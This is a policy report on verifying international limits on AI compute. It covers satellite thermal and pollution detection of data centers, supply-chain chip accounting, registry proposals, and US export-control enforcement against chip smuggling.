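A thermal infrared camera records the radiation that warm surfaces give off, so it works at night, and it can be used without the host's permission. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising for detecting concealed data centers, because the large amount of heat they produce is difficult to mask.

A thermal camera's resolution limits what it can show. The thermal pixels of Landsat 8, a US government satellite, are 100 meters wide, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). A 10 MW data center with a footprint of 2,000 square meters would fill a fifth of one pixel. HotSat-2, a newer satellite run by the company SatVu, has a resolution of 3.5 meters, so the same building would cover about 160 pixels.

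At that resolution an analyst can compare individual pieces of equipment. A cooling unit or transformer is warmer than its surroundings when under load, but not after it has been idle for a while. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) presents an image of a Bitcoin mine in Rockdale and claims that such images reveal which units in the electrical yard are working. It also claims that they often show a new data center starting up days or weeks before its owner announces it. If so, thermal images would be a more direct sign of operation than blurred fans and parked cars.

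So far the published evidence is a demonstration by the seller, SatVu, which gives no error rates and no comparison with metered power. The location of the cryptocurrency mine it imaged was public, and *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, a Space.com article, puts the mine's consumption at 700 MW, seventy times that of a 10 MW site. SatVu also advertises monitoring "regardless of weather", but clouds block infrared light, and Teague and colleagues describe the resulting gaps as persistent for conventional thermal satellites.

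Much of a data center's heat leaves in moving air or water vapor, which a thermal camera barely registers, so an image shows surface temperatures but not how many megawatts the site uses. Warm chillers are good evidence that a building is running, but they reveal little about how many chips it holds. They also look much the same on a cryptocurrency mine as on an AI data center. Thermal imaging seems best suited to an agreement that requires known sites to shut down, because night images would make it riskier to run the machines between daytime passes.

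### Sites that generate their own power

A data center with its own generators may not appear in any utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten consider on-site generation a relatively easy way to defeat power monitoring at any scale, because the suspected party then controls the only meter.

It is also becoming normal for data centers to generate their own electricity. Institute for Energy Research's *Despite Hype, the Top 10 Data Center States Averaged 14.46¢ Per Kwh* cites a count by the firm Cleanview of at least 46 data centers that do so, with a combined 56 gigawatts. That is nearly four times the computing power of all the sites in Epoch AI's census combined, so most of it must not have been built yet. As more commercial sites generate their own power, a verifier has less reason to be suspicious of a site that is missing from the grid.

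However, pollution from gas generators can be detectable from space. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) reports that a NASA instrument called TEMPO detected pollution from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2, the xAI site in Memphis, and that the researchers could also estimate the plant's emissions. The plant is about 1.5 kilometers from the site, in Mississippi. In July 2026 the site held roughly 770,000 AI chips and needed nearly 1 gigawatt.

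This TEMPO result was measured, which makes it stronger than most of the evidence for physical signals, but it comes from an easy case. The researchers knew where the plant was, and its output was about a hundred times what a 10 MW site needs. Each TEMPO pixel covers 9 square kilometers, so exhaust from a small generator would mix with exhaust from traffic and factories. The instrument scans the contiguous United States every hour but does not cover China. Detecting nitrogen oxides shows only that someone is burning fuel, so a verifier would need other evidence to learn what the electricity was for.

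### Noise, vibration and network traffic

Fans and compressors shake the ground and make noise, and computers emit electromagnetic radiation. Sensors for all three have to be close to the building, so Koopmanschap and Barten describe them as a way to confirm a suspicion about a particular address rather than to search a country. They consider the sensors most useful at suspected underground sites, where cameras are useless, but add that damping the vibrations could defeat the method. Their assessment is expert judgment and includes no estimates of detection rates.

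A data center is also easier to hear than to identify by its sound. In a September 2026 study, Teague and colleagues pointed out that transformers hum at twice the frequency of the power supply, 100 or 120 hertz, and that pumping stations, wind farms and other installations on the same kind of supply do too. They judged that underwater data centers would be feasible for frontier training only under demanding conditions and would be hard to find once built. They considered underground or disguised sites on land the likelier route to evasion.

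Network traffic is the least useful of these signals to outsiders. During training, chips exchange enormous amounts of data, but over cables inside the building. The outside lines carry only occasional transfers, such as downloads of training data or copies of the finished model, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a careful operator could remove even that weak signal. A large electrical load with almost no internet traffic would look odd at a commercial data center but not at a smelter.

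## Counting the chips that factories make and tracing their owners

Satellite images, power records and heat all reveal less as a site gets smaller. A verifier can partly avoid this problem by counting chips at the factory and tracing where they go. If it knows how many AI chips exist and where most of them are, the number left over is the most that anyone can be hiding, however well they have disguised the site. This method, called chip accounting, is possible because the supply chain runs through very few companies.

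### Where a verifier could count

An AI chip is a package of several parts. Logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed them data. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has two logic dies and eight memory stacks. Different factories supply these parts, so a verifier can count them in several places.

| Stage | Main companies | What a verifier could count |
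|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML | Machines delivered, and to which factories |
| Logic dies | TSMC; SMIC in China | Wafers (silicon discs) processed and working dies |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron; CXMT in China | Stacks shipped, and to whom |
| Packaging | TSMC | Finished chips |
| Server assembly | Firms such as Dell and Supermicro | Chips received and servers shipped |
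| Purchase | Mostly large cloud companies | Chips delivered and installed |

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC dominates packaging as well as fabrication, and that no other company can package these chips at a comparable scale or with as few defects.

A verifier can check counts from different stages of production against each other. Each Blackwell needs eight memory stacks, so if the verifier counts a million Blackwells but memory makers ship enough stacks for 1.1 million, it can ask whether another 100,000 chips were made. Epoch AI already does a rough version of this with public estimates. Its *AI chip components documentation* describes comparing the parts needed for its estimated chip sales with outside estimates of how many parts the industry supplied.

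A wafer count never gives the exact number of usable chips, because some dies are defective and outsiders rarely know how many. In an example from a 2026 Epoch AI report on Huawei, a defect rate that leaves 70% of small phone dies usable would leave only 12% of large AI chip dies usable. A factory that reported 55% of its dies as usable when the true share was 60% would have 9% more chips than it declared. Counting finished packages is therefore more reliable than counting wafers.

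### Why a secret factory is unlikely today

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex, and they expect this to hold for some years. They give no size or cost estimate, but China's national industry struggles to make such chips even in the open, and a hidden factory is unlikely to do better. The US and Dutch governments have blocked sales of ASML's most advanced machines to China since 2019, and Epoch AI expects no Chinese replacement until after 2030. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to pass each wafer repeatedly through older machines. Its best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

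That reasoning applies only to the best chips. Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half the calculating speed of an H100, so 20,000 of them could do the work of 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that covert factories will become feasible as thresholds fall, but argue that such a factory would still be easier to find than the data centers it supplied.

A state could also understate the output of an open factory or order chips from abroad under another name, either of which would cost less than building a secret factory. According to Epoch AI, Huawei used Sophgo, a shell company, to buy about $500 million of wafers from TSMC in 2024. A verifier counting TSMC's wafers that year would have had the correct total but attributed these wafers to Sophgo instead of Huawei.

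### The balance

Chip accounting is a subtraction:

chips unaccounted for = chips produced − chips located − chips confirmed as retired

No public source has figures for every term. The closest substitute is Epoch AI's data on chip owners, which replaces "located" with "traced to an owner". Koopmanschap and Barten report it as follows:

| Category | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | 20.2 million | 100% |
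| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China as a whole | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other owners, some known and some not | 3.36 million | 17% |

Koopmanschap and Barten call these "chips", but the unit is H100-equivalents. The Chinese figure, for example, can't be a count of physical chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which adds up China's chips source by source, estimates that Chinese customers legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, a weak Nvidia model, and that these amount to only 224,000 H100-equivalents. An inspector counting hardware would need the number of each model, because it takes almost seven H20s to equal one H100. The conversion also covers only peak calculating speed. ChinaTalk argues that the H20, which has unusually fast memory, may be better than an H100 at answering users' questions.

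The 20.2 million figure is also out of date, since it runs only to about the end of 2025. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* adds that Google's own chips, bought through Broadcom, supplied another 2 million in the third quarter of 2026. The world stock at the end of 2026 should therefore be above 43 million, with more than half of it less than a year old. Rapid growth helps a verifier who starts counting early, because old chips with poor records soon become a small part of the total.

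### What a 1% error could hide

A 1% error in a count of 20.2 million H100-equivalents would be about 200,000, which Epoch AI gives as the size of the world's largest AI data center in February 2025, xAI's Colossus 1. At 40% utilization, 200,000 H100s would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. A violator could also divide them among twenty sites of 10,000, each near the limit of what public satellite methods can find. If the stock were 43 million, a 1% error would be more than twice as large.

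Subtraction alone could rule out a single hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents only if the 2025 total were accurate to one part in 2,000. Public estimates are much less accurate. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two. Those intervals mostly apply to particular chips and periods, and some errors will cancel in the total, but even a 10% error would be 2 million H100-equivalents. Omitting the nine smaller Chinese chip designers in ChinaTalk's count, whose chips add up to about 200,000 H100-equivalents, would by itself cause an error of about 1%.

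A verifier with access to company ledgers could count production much more accurately, but would still have to account for chips in transit. Epoch AI counts a chip when the seller delivers it, often to a server maker, and installation can take weeks or months more. If the average delay were one month, about 1.9 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia's 2026 output would be in transit at any time. A buyer could claim for a while that a missing shipment was only late.

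Retired chips create a similar loophole. Epoch AI doesn't subtract them from its count, reasoning that they are few compared with new sales. They would matter more under a treaty, because a government could report working chips as broken. In a stock of 4 million H100-equivalents, a false claim that 5% had burned out would hide 200,000.

Koopmanschap and Barten use the balance to set a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. They think further work could trace much of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents that have no named owner, leaving about a million untraced. The limit holds only if the total is right and the identified owners are honest. A government could take chips from a company that is publicly recorded as owning them.

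### How owners are identified

Epoch AI mostly infers who owns the chips from financial data. Its calculation for Nvidia chips uses no delivery records or serial numbers. It starts from Nvidia's statements to investors, which attribute about half of the company's data center revenue to its four or five largest cloud customers. It then divides that revenue using analysts' estimates, which give Microsoft about 21%, and checks the result against each customer's capital spending. A constant 11% share for Meta would have meant that Nvidia's part of Meta's spending fell during 2025, which seemed wrong during an AI building boom, so the analysts raised Meta's share to about 13%.

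The method does well where independent figures exist. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, told US financial regulators how many chips and megawatts it had. Epoch AI extended those figures to the end of 2025 and calculated that the chips should have earned about $4.93 billion that year, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. The calculation assumed rental prices and 80% utilization, so the match may be partly luck. A secret government project would not file such disclosures.

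The "other" owners include dozens of smaller cloud companies, firms that buy chips for their own use, research laboratories, and national AI projects backed by governments outside the United States. The category must also contain most of the chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI separately estimates the smuggled total at 300,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025.

### From owner to address to user

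Knowing who owns a chip can reveal almost nothing about where it is. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and these companies operate data centers in many countries. When Epoch AI had traced 78% of the world's AI compute to an owning company, its satellite census had found the buildings for only 15%. The census now covers about 46%. Epoch AI has also begun using customs records to estimate how much compute each country holds, though these estimates don't identify the buildings. It finds that since 2022 about 72% of compute has gone to the United States and 10% to China, including the chips China makes.

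Ownership is just as poor a guide to use. When a cloud company rents chips to an AI developer, Epoch AI assigns them to the cloud company. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing separate estimates of who uses compute, which cover five leading developers (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

Renting can also put the chips and their users in different countries. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, describes four Chinese engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 to train a model on about 300 rented servers. Sending their data over the internet could have taken months, so they carried it in suitcases holding 15 hard drives each. A registry could have listed the servers' owner and address correctly without showing whose model they were training. Monitoring the building's internet traffic would also have missed the data.

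### China's own production

Foreign observers have the least access to chips that China makes for itself. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the country's largest AI chip designer, will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips, up from 800,000 in 2025. They amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Fast memory is the scarcest part, so the analysts worked out how many chips each source of memory could support:

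| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | A press report of Huawei's plans |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign stockpile and smuggled HBM | Stockpile size minus past use, plus smuggling |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese-made HBM | Analysts' figures for factory capacity |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | Unusual revenue at two Samsung distributors |

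Epoch AI's stockpile calculation begins with about 13 million high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks that Chinese firms acquired before a US ban in December 2024. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei and subtracts the stacks used in Huawei's earlier chips. It calls its smuggling figure speculative. The table also suggests a weakness in monitoring HBM as a chokepoint, since half of Huawei's units this year don't use it.

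Other figures for Huawei differ by a factor of two or more. The Wall Street Journal reported 1.5 million units, which agrees with the estimate by Epoch AI, which cites the report. But in leaked remarks to investors, Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, put Huawei's capacity for the year at 750,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Liang said that DeepSeek needed 200,000 Ascend 950s and could get only 16,000. The 750,000 may refer to the 950PR alone, since it equals Epoch AI's figure for that model. If it was the total, the difference is about 440,000 H100-equivalents, more than 2% of the 2025 world count.

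The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. The analysis must start from a much lower figure than Epoch AI's 2026 estimate, because a hundred times that estimate would be 88 million H100-equivalents, close to what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. Epoch AI gets a comparably low figure only when it limits its count to chips with Chinese-made HBM.

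ChinaTalk estimates China's total access to compute at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Domestic chips contribute about 904,000, legal imports 460,000 and smuggled chips 452,000. The largest and least certain part, roughly a million, is compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. A companion article estimated how much compute China's AI models would require and also arrived at about 2.8 million, but ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within a factor of ten. Its Huawei and legal-import figures come largely from Epoch AI, so its agreement with Epoch on those items is not independent confirmation.

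A government's declaration of its AI compute would be hard to check against such estimates. A reader's comment under the ChinaTalk article cites an official Chinese speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 FLOP per second) at the end of 2025. If the figure counts 16-bit calculations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, near the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk's figures imply are inside China. If it counts 8-bit calculations, which an H100 performs twice as fast, it equals only about 0.8 million. A treaty would have to specify the number format before anyone could show that a declaration was false.

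Physical evidence covers little of this production so far. Epoch AI places 81,000 H100-equivalents at Huawei's Horinger campus, about 9% of the company's estimated 2026 output. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, so underestimating output by 10% would miss more than a million.

### Proposals for a registry

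A chip registry would record each chip's owner and location and be updated whenever a chip moved. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include one. Six also track production, which would let a verifier notice unregistered chips. Only three include inspections of chip factories.

The most detailed plan for existing chips comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require every owner of more than 16 H100-equivalents to report them to their own government. Governments would check those reports against several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell, HPE, Supermicro and Lenovo. Large data centers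 could stay where they are under monitoring, but owners of clusters smaller than 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips into shared, monitored facilities. Governments could buy broken chips to prevent anyone from repairing them for secret use.

The deadlines run from the largest clusters to the smallest:

| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Deadline for registration | Time such a cluster needs for a 10^24 FLOP run |
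|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 11.7 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 731 days |

Each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a training run at the proposed limit. This assumes that every chip runs at full speed. At 40% utilization, the runs would take two and a half times as long, which leaves the authorities some margin.

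Foreign verifiers would see less than the host government. Scher and colleagues suggest that these verifiers check samples of the sales records, arguing that even a classified program probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. If ten of 10,000 sales records were false, a random 5% sample would have a 40% chance of including at least one of them. With 100 false records, the chance would be over 99%. A cheat would therefore prefer to falsify a few large sales, so a sensible verifier would check every large sale and sample only the small ones. The argument about traceable channels is strong for Nvidia's chips, because the company's records are outside China, but much weaker for Huawei's, because a Chinese government that wanted to cheat could also alter the seller's books.

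### The surveillance objection

Plan A, a proposed international deal to slow AI development, would require chip factories, large buyers and data centers to register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would also need permission to resell chips. Critics have called these rules an "Orwellian dystopia" and a "global panopticon". Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, published in Astral Codex Ten in July 2026, compares them with how the United States regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax. Manufacturers and pharmacies that handle these medicines also register and accept inspections, and pharmacies enter each sale in a database that doctors can read. The system causes paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages, but a month of Xanax costs about $14 and most people never notice the rules. Alexander argues that chip factories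 should be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and larger companies own them.

The comparison is persuasive for factories and large data centers, where a registry would add inspections to businesses that governments already regulate. It fits Scher and colleagues' proposal less well. Their limit of 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, would cover some university groups and small companies, and they recommend sting operations and monitoring of black markets to find small clusters. Alexander separates the direct effects of a rule from the effects of enforcing it, and cites no-knock raids in the campaign against cocaine as harmful enforcement. A search for small undeclared clusters would resemble that campaign more than pharmacy inspections, though far fewer people own 16 H100s than use illegal drugs. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement creates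 some risk of authoritarianism, which they consider smaller than the risk on the present course. Plan A also goes beyond a registry, since its chips would eventually carry software that let either the United States or China stop them.

Alexander writes that Plan A would not require owners of phones and laptops to have a license. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on such devices would take 5–10% of all those in the world. Powerful graphics cards are a harder case. According to 80,000 Hours, Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design cards in 2026 to use for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis. A registry that also left them out would miss a real source of compute, but one that included the graphics cards would cover ordinary buyers, whom Alexander expects the rules to spare.

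## Export records, customs data and smuggling cases

No government runs a full chip registry yet, but the United States has controlled exports of its best AI chips to China since 2022. Investigators enforcing those controls have spent four years tracing chips through paperwork, which is the closest thing to a field test of using trade records to check a treaty. A large flaw in the comparison is that the smugglers were hiding from American officials, while selling the banned chips is legal inside China. Investigators have therefore found useful evidence in Chinese tenders, customs figures and published AI models. A Chinese government that was itself breaking a treaty could suppress all of these.

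### What US law requires

Since October 2022, sellers have needed a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send advanced AI chips to China. BIS widened the rule in October 2023. In April 2025 it extended the license requirement to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, but the government lifted that restriction in July.

The largest easing of US export controls came in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a faster version of the H100. Washington approved sales in January 2026, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to 80,000 Hours. Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise* reports that the US government takes 25% of the revenue from H20 and H200 sales and still bars Nvidia from exporting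 its newer Blackwell chips to China.

The rules also depend on the buyer's nationality. According to BTW Media, BIS clarified in 2026 that a seller needs a license to supply chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary in Malaysia. But a Chinese company may generally rent the same chips from a foreign data center. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls renting "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import chips. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would let BIS regulate such rentals.

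An October 2026 legal advisory on Mondaq gives the maximum criminal penalty as 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, but courts can be far more lenient. In June 2026 a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to one year and one day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

### The paper trail of one shipment

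A lawful export leaves a series of records made by different people, and an investigator looks for places where they disagree.

| Record | Who makes it | What an investigator compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Export license | BIS, on the seller's application | The buyer, quantity and destination on the invoice |
| End-use statement | The buyer | The buyer's real business |
| Purchase order and invoice | Buyer and seller | The chip model and quantity on the license |
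| Electronic export filing | The exporter or its freight agent, before departure | The license and the invoice |
| Air waybill or bill of lading, with tracking data | The carrier | The destination in the export filing |
| Customs entry | The importer | The description and value on the waybill |
| Warehouse receipt and inventory log | The receiving site | The quantity shipped |

Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors take a random sample of chips and follow each one through the whole series. BIS already has the authority to do this, but Avellar and Grunewald are unsure how systematically it does so. They think language models could automate much of the reading.

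The American filing covers only goods that leave the United States. A server shipped from a Taiwanese factory to Malaysia appears in Taiwanese and Malaysian customs records instead, and BIS needs those governments' help to see them.

Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks "low" for effectiveness, meaning that a moderately resourced cheat acting alone could defeat them. Forgery and resale are two reasons. Nvidia supplies server makers and a few large distributors, and the distributors sell to many small resellers around the world. An American seller is liable for what a reseller does only if the seller knew of the plan, but it must investigate "red flags" and may not deliberately avoid learning about them. Once a foreign company owns the chips, tracing them further would require that company's records. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore use document checks mainly to confirm that American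 companies and their subsidiaries are not themselves selling to prohibited customers.

### How a Houston company got past the records

The case of Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, shows how export and customs records fail. The US Department of Justice reports that Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy, reconstructed the scheme from court documents.

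In October 2024 Hao Global bought 60 circuit boards, each holding up to eight H100s, from Lenovo for $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the chips were for an American user, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. A domestic sale needs no export license, so Lenovo had little to check except Hsu's statement. A courier collected the boards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and on to Hong Kong.

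Hsu next ordered 2,400 chips, this time naming an AI company in Thailand as the user. BIS agents detained the initial shipment in Atlanta in February 2025. The smugglers then moved to warehouses around New York, where workers covered the Nvidia labels with those of a made-up brand, "SANDKYAN". Prosecutors say the group exported those chips to Canada as "adapters". A clerk checking such a shipment against its papers might have found nothing wrong, because the false label on the box matched the false description on the form.

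In early May 2025 agents received a tip about pallets of Nvidia chips in a New Jersey warehouse, and two days later they sent an undercover agent. After BIS removed the chips, the smugglers believed that thieves had taken them and paid the undercover agent a $1 million ransom. BIS let the smugglers inspect the goods under surveillance cameras and detained the shipment when they returned with three trucks. Two other men face charges in the case and have pleaded not guilty.

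Hao Global had ordered about 7,000 chips, and 1,776 of them are believed to have reached China. The seizures therefore stopped most of the order, but 1,776 H100s could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the lowest limit in the treaty proposals, in about 16 days.

### Other cases

Other cases also involve false statements about the end user. Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 for allegedly misleading Dell and Super Micro about who would receive their servers. *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025) reported that the servers had gone on to Malaysia. According to *AI Chip Smuggling*, an analysis by the British think tank BISI, an FBI investigation led in March 2026 to the arrest of three people accused of using false end-use certificates to order 750 servers worth about $170 million. At eight chips per server, that would be 6,000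 chips.

The sums have since grown. In October, McLoone (2026), in *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*, reported that federal agents had arrested the owner of a California technology company for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China.

Smuggling can also start after a lawful delivery with accurate paperwork. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* summarizes a report, based on six unnamed sources, that dealers lawfully shipped Blackwell servers to data centers in Southeast Asia, where Nvidia or its partners installed and tested them. The dealers then allegedly took the servers apart, passed them through customs under false descriptions and rebuilt them in China. Nvidia called the report "far-fetched" (Alleyne, 2025, *Nvidia Calls DeepSeek Smuggling Claims 'Far-Fetched'*). If the account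 is true, matching invoices, waybills and warehouse receipts would have proved only that the chips had reached Southeast Asia.

### What customs statistics can show

Customs services publish monthly totals by country and type of product, so anyone can look for sudden changes. In one well-known example, Malaysia's imports of graphics processors (GPUs, which include Nvidia's AI chips) rose from $627 million in February 2025 to $2.74 billion in April. Imports for the first four months totaled $6.45 billion, more than in all of 2024. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) traces the example to an X user who compiled Taiwanese government data. Many commentators suspected that the chips were going on to China.

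There were innocent explanations too. Malaysia hosts many of the data centers that rent chips to foreign customers, and buyers had reason to hurry because a stricter export rule was due to take effect on 15 May, though the US government later decided not to enforce it.

Customs categories are also crude. Servers fall under code 8471.50 of the international customs system, and Nvidia declares its AI chips and graphics cards under 8473.30, a code for computer parts. 3DTested acknowledges that these codes alone cannot distinguish AI servers from cheap laptops. Chips that smugglers declare as adapters may not appear under either code.

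The servers in the Super Micro smuggling case cost about $31,000 per chip. At that price, $6.45 billion would have bought over 200,000 chips in four months. Yet Epoch AI estimates that Malaysia imported about 275,000 Nvidia AI chips in all of 2024 and 2025, according to UA.News' *Study finds traces of Blackwell in Chinese AI models*. Both figures could be right if a large share of two years' imports arrived in those four months, but it is at least as likely that much of the money bought other things.

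Trade statistics can help show whether a measure had an effect. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said Washington wanted Malaysia to track Nvidia chips closely, so that servers would "not suddenly move to another ship" (Taipei Times, 2025). Malaysia later began requiring export permits for AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. Importers had evidently been declaring these servers openly to Chinese customs. The fall does not show how many of the servers held banned chips, or whether the trade moved to another country.

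### Single shipments and public tenders

For some countries, commercial databases list individual shipments and name the goods and companies involved. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit trade through public records, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

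Company registers, press reports and website registrations can show who is behind a name on a shipping record. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an open-source investigation group, found that a Vietnamese company, Etron Vietnam, had sent 24 Nvidia A100 chips to Elb International in Hong Kong in 2024. A press article identified Elb as a subsidiary of Suzhou Etron, an electronics manufacturer listed in Shanghai. In the Houston case, a Hong Kong buyer called Fortune Global had no ownership link to Shengda, a Shenzhen logistics company, but someone had set up Fortune Global's website with a Shengda email address.

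Chinese public institutions also publish their purchases. For a 2024 investigation with the New York Times, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted chips. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) describes a later search, covering July 2025 to mid-January 2026, that found at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million. Sellers often bundled the chips into large orders with many other products.

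The Wire China describes a study of more than 3,800 Chinese military tenders from 2019 to 2025. Buyers asked for specific AI chip models 540 times, and nearly half of those requests were for Nvidia's A100 and A800. The tenders are evidence of demand, but they do not indicate whether the military received the chips.

These investigations show that the trade exists and identify some of the participants, but they capture very little of it. $13.4 million would buy about 450 chips at $30,000 each, roughly 0.1% of the number Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved. C4ADS warns that its findings almost certainly understate the total.

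### How many chips smugglers moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) explains the basis for the group's estimate that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been diverted to China by the end of 2025. The median is 660,000, about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. The first was to count the chips that left legitimate owners, using a database of indictments and press investigations. The cases in it add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for almost 90% of that. One is the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion worth of servers by people linked to Super Micro, one of whom has pleaded guilty, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The other is a gap of 50,000 chips at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had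 imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nvidia says that Megaspeed's data centers are legitimate and that Nvidia staff have inspected them.

To allow for false allegations and undiscovered smuggling, Epoch AI then assumed that about 80% of the reporting was accurate and that the known cases represented 25% of all diversion. Those figures give about 900,000 (282,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25). The model's median for this method is only 530,000, partly because Epoch AI allowed for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China. The 25% is an informed guess based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, though a footnote to the same report gives the upper end as 60%.

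The other method starts with sellers inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors in 2024 (38 to 150) by the number of chips each sold in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own smuggling, which gave a median of 700,000. The two results are similar, which is some reassurance, but both ranges are so wide that they would probably have overlapped anyway.

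Other published estimates don't provide much of a check either. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, within a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk based its total of 452,000 H100-equivalents on that estimate, and Epoch AI used the think tank's method of counting vendors.

An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that assembling data centers from smuggled products is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, also thinks schemes like Hsu's are unlikely to supply the clusters of 100,000 chips or more that frontier development needs, but could supply research institutes or military users. China's foreign ministry told reporters that Beijing requires Chinese companies to obey local laws and opposes pressure on other countries to restrict cooperation with China,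 according to Fortune (2025).

The main problem for a verifier is that the range is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, enough for 130 hidden sites of 10,000 each.

### Checks on customers

Exporters already verify a buyer's name, address and financial statements. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald would also require them to collect the names of the buyer's executives and real owners, the intended use and the address of the data center, and to check these against US government lists of restricted companies. Commercial software can search corporate records for hidden links, but a front company missing from the software's database would pass the check.

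An auditor would then check the exporter's work, though no system for accrediting such auditors exists yet. Under this proposal, software at BIS would compare the customer reports with licenses and shipping records and flag any large buyer without a report. The weakness is that exporters would first have to identify those buyers.

Hao Global, a Houston shell company, ordered $160 million worth of AI chips. That fits one of BIS's red flags, an order out of proportion to the buyer's business. Lenovo says Hsu falsified his identity and paperwork. Grunewald told The Wire China that the open question is whether Lenovo should have investigated more thoroughly.

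Cloud companies could run similar checks on customers who rent compute, since they can estimate each customer's total use from billing records. A customer could stay under a limit by dividing a project among several providers, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

### Payments

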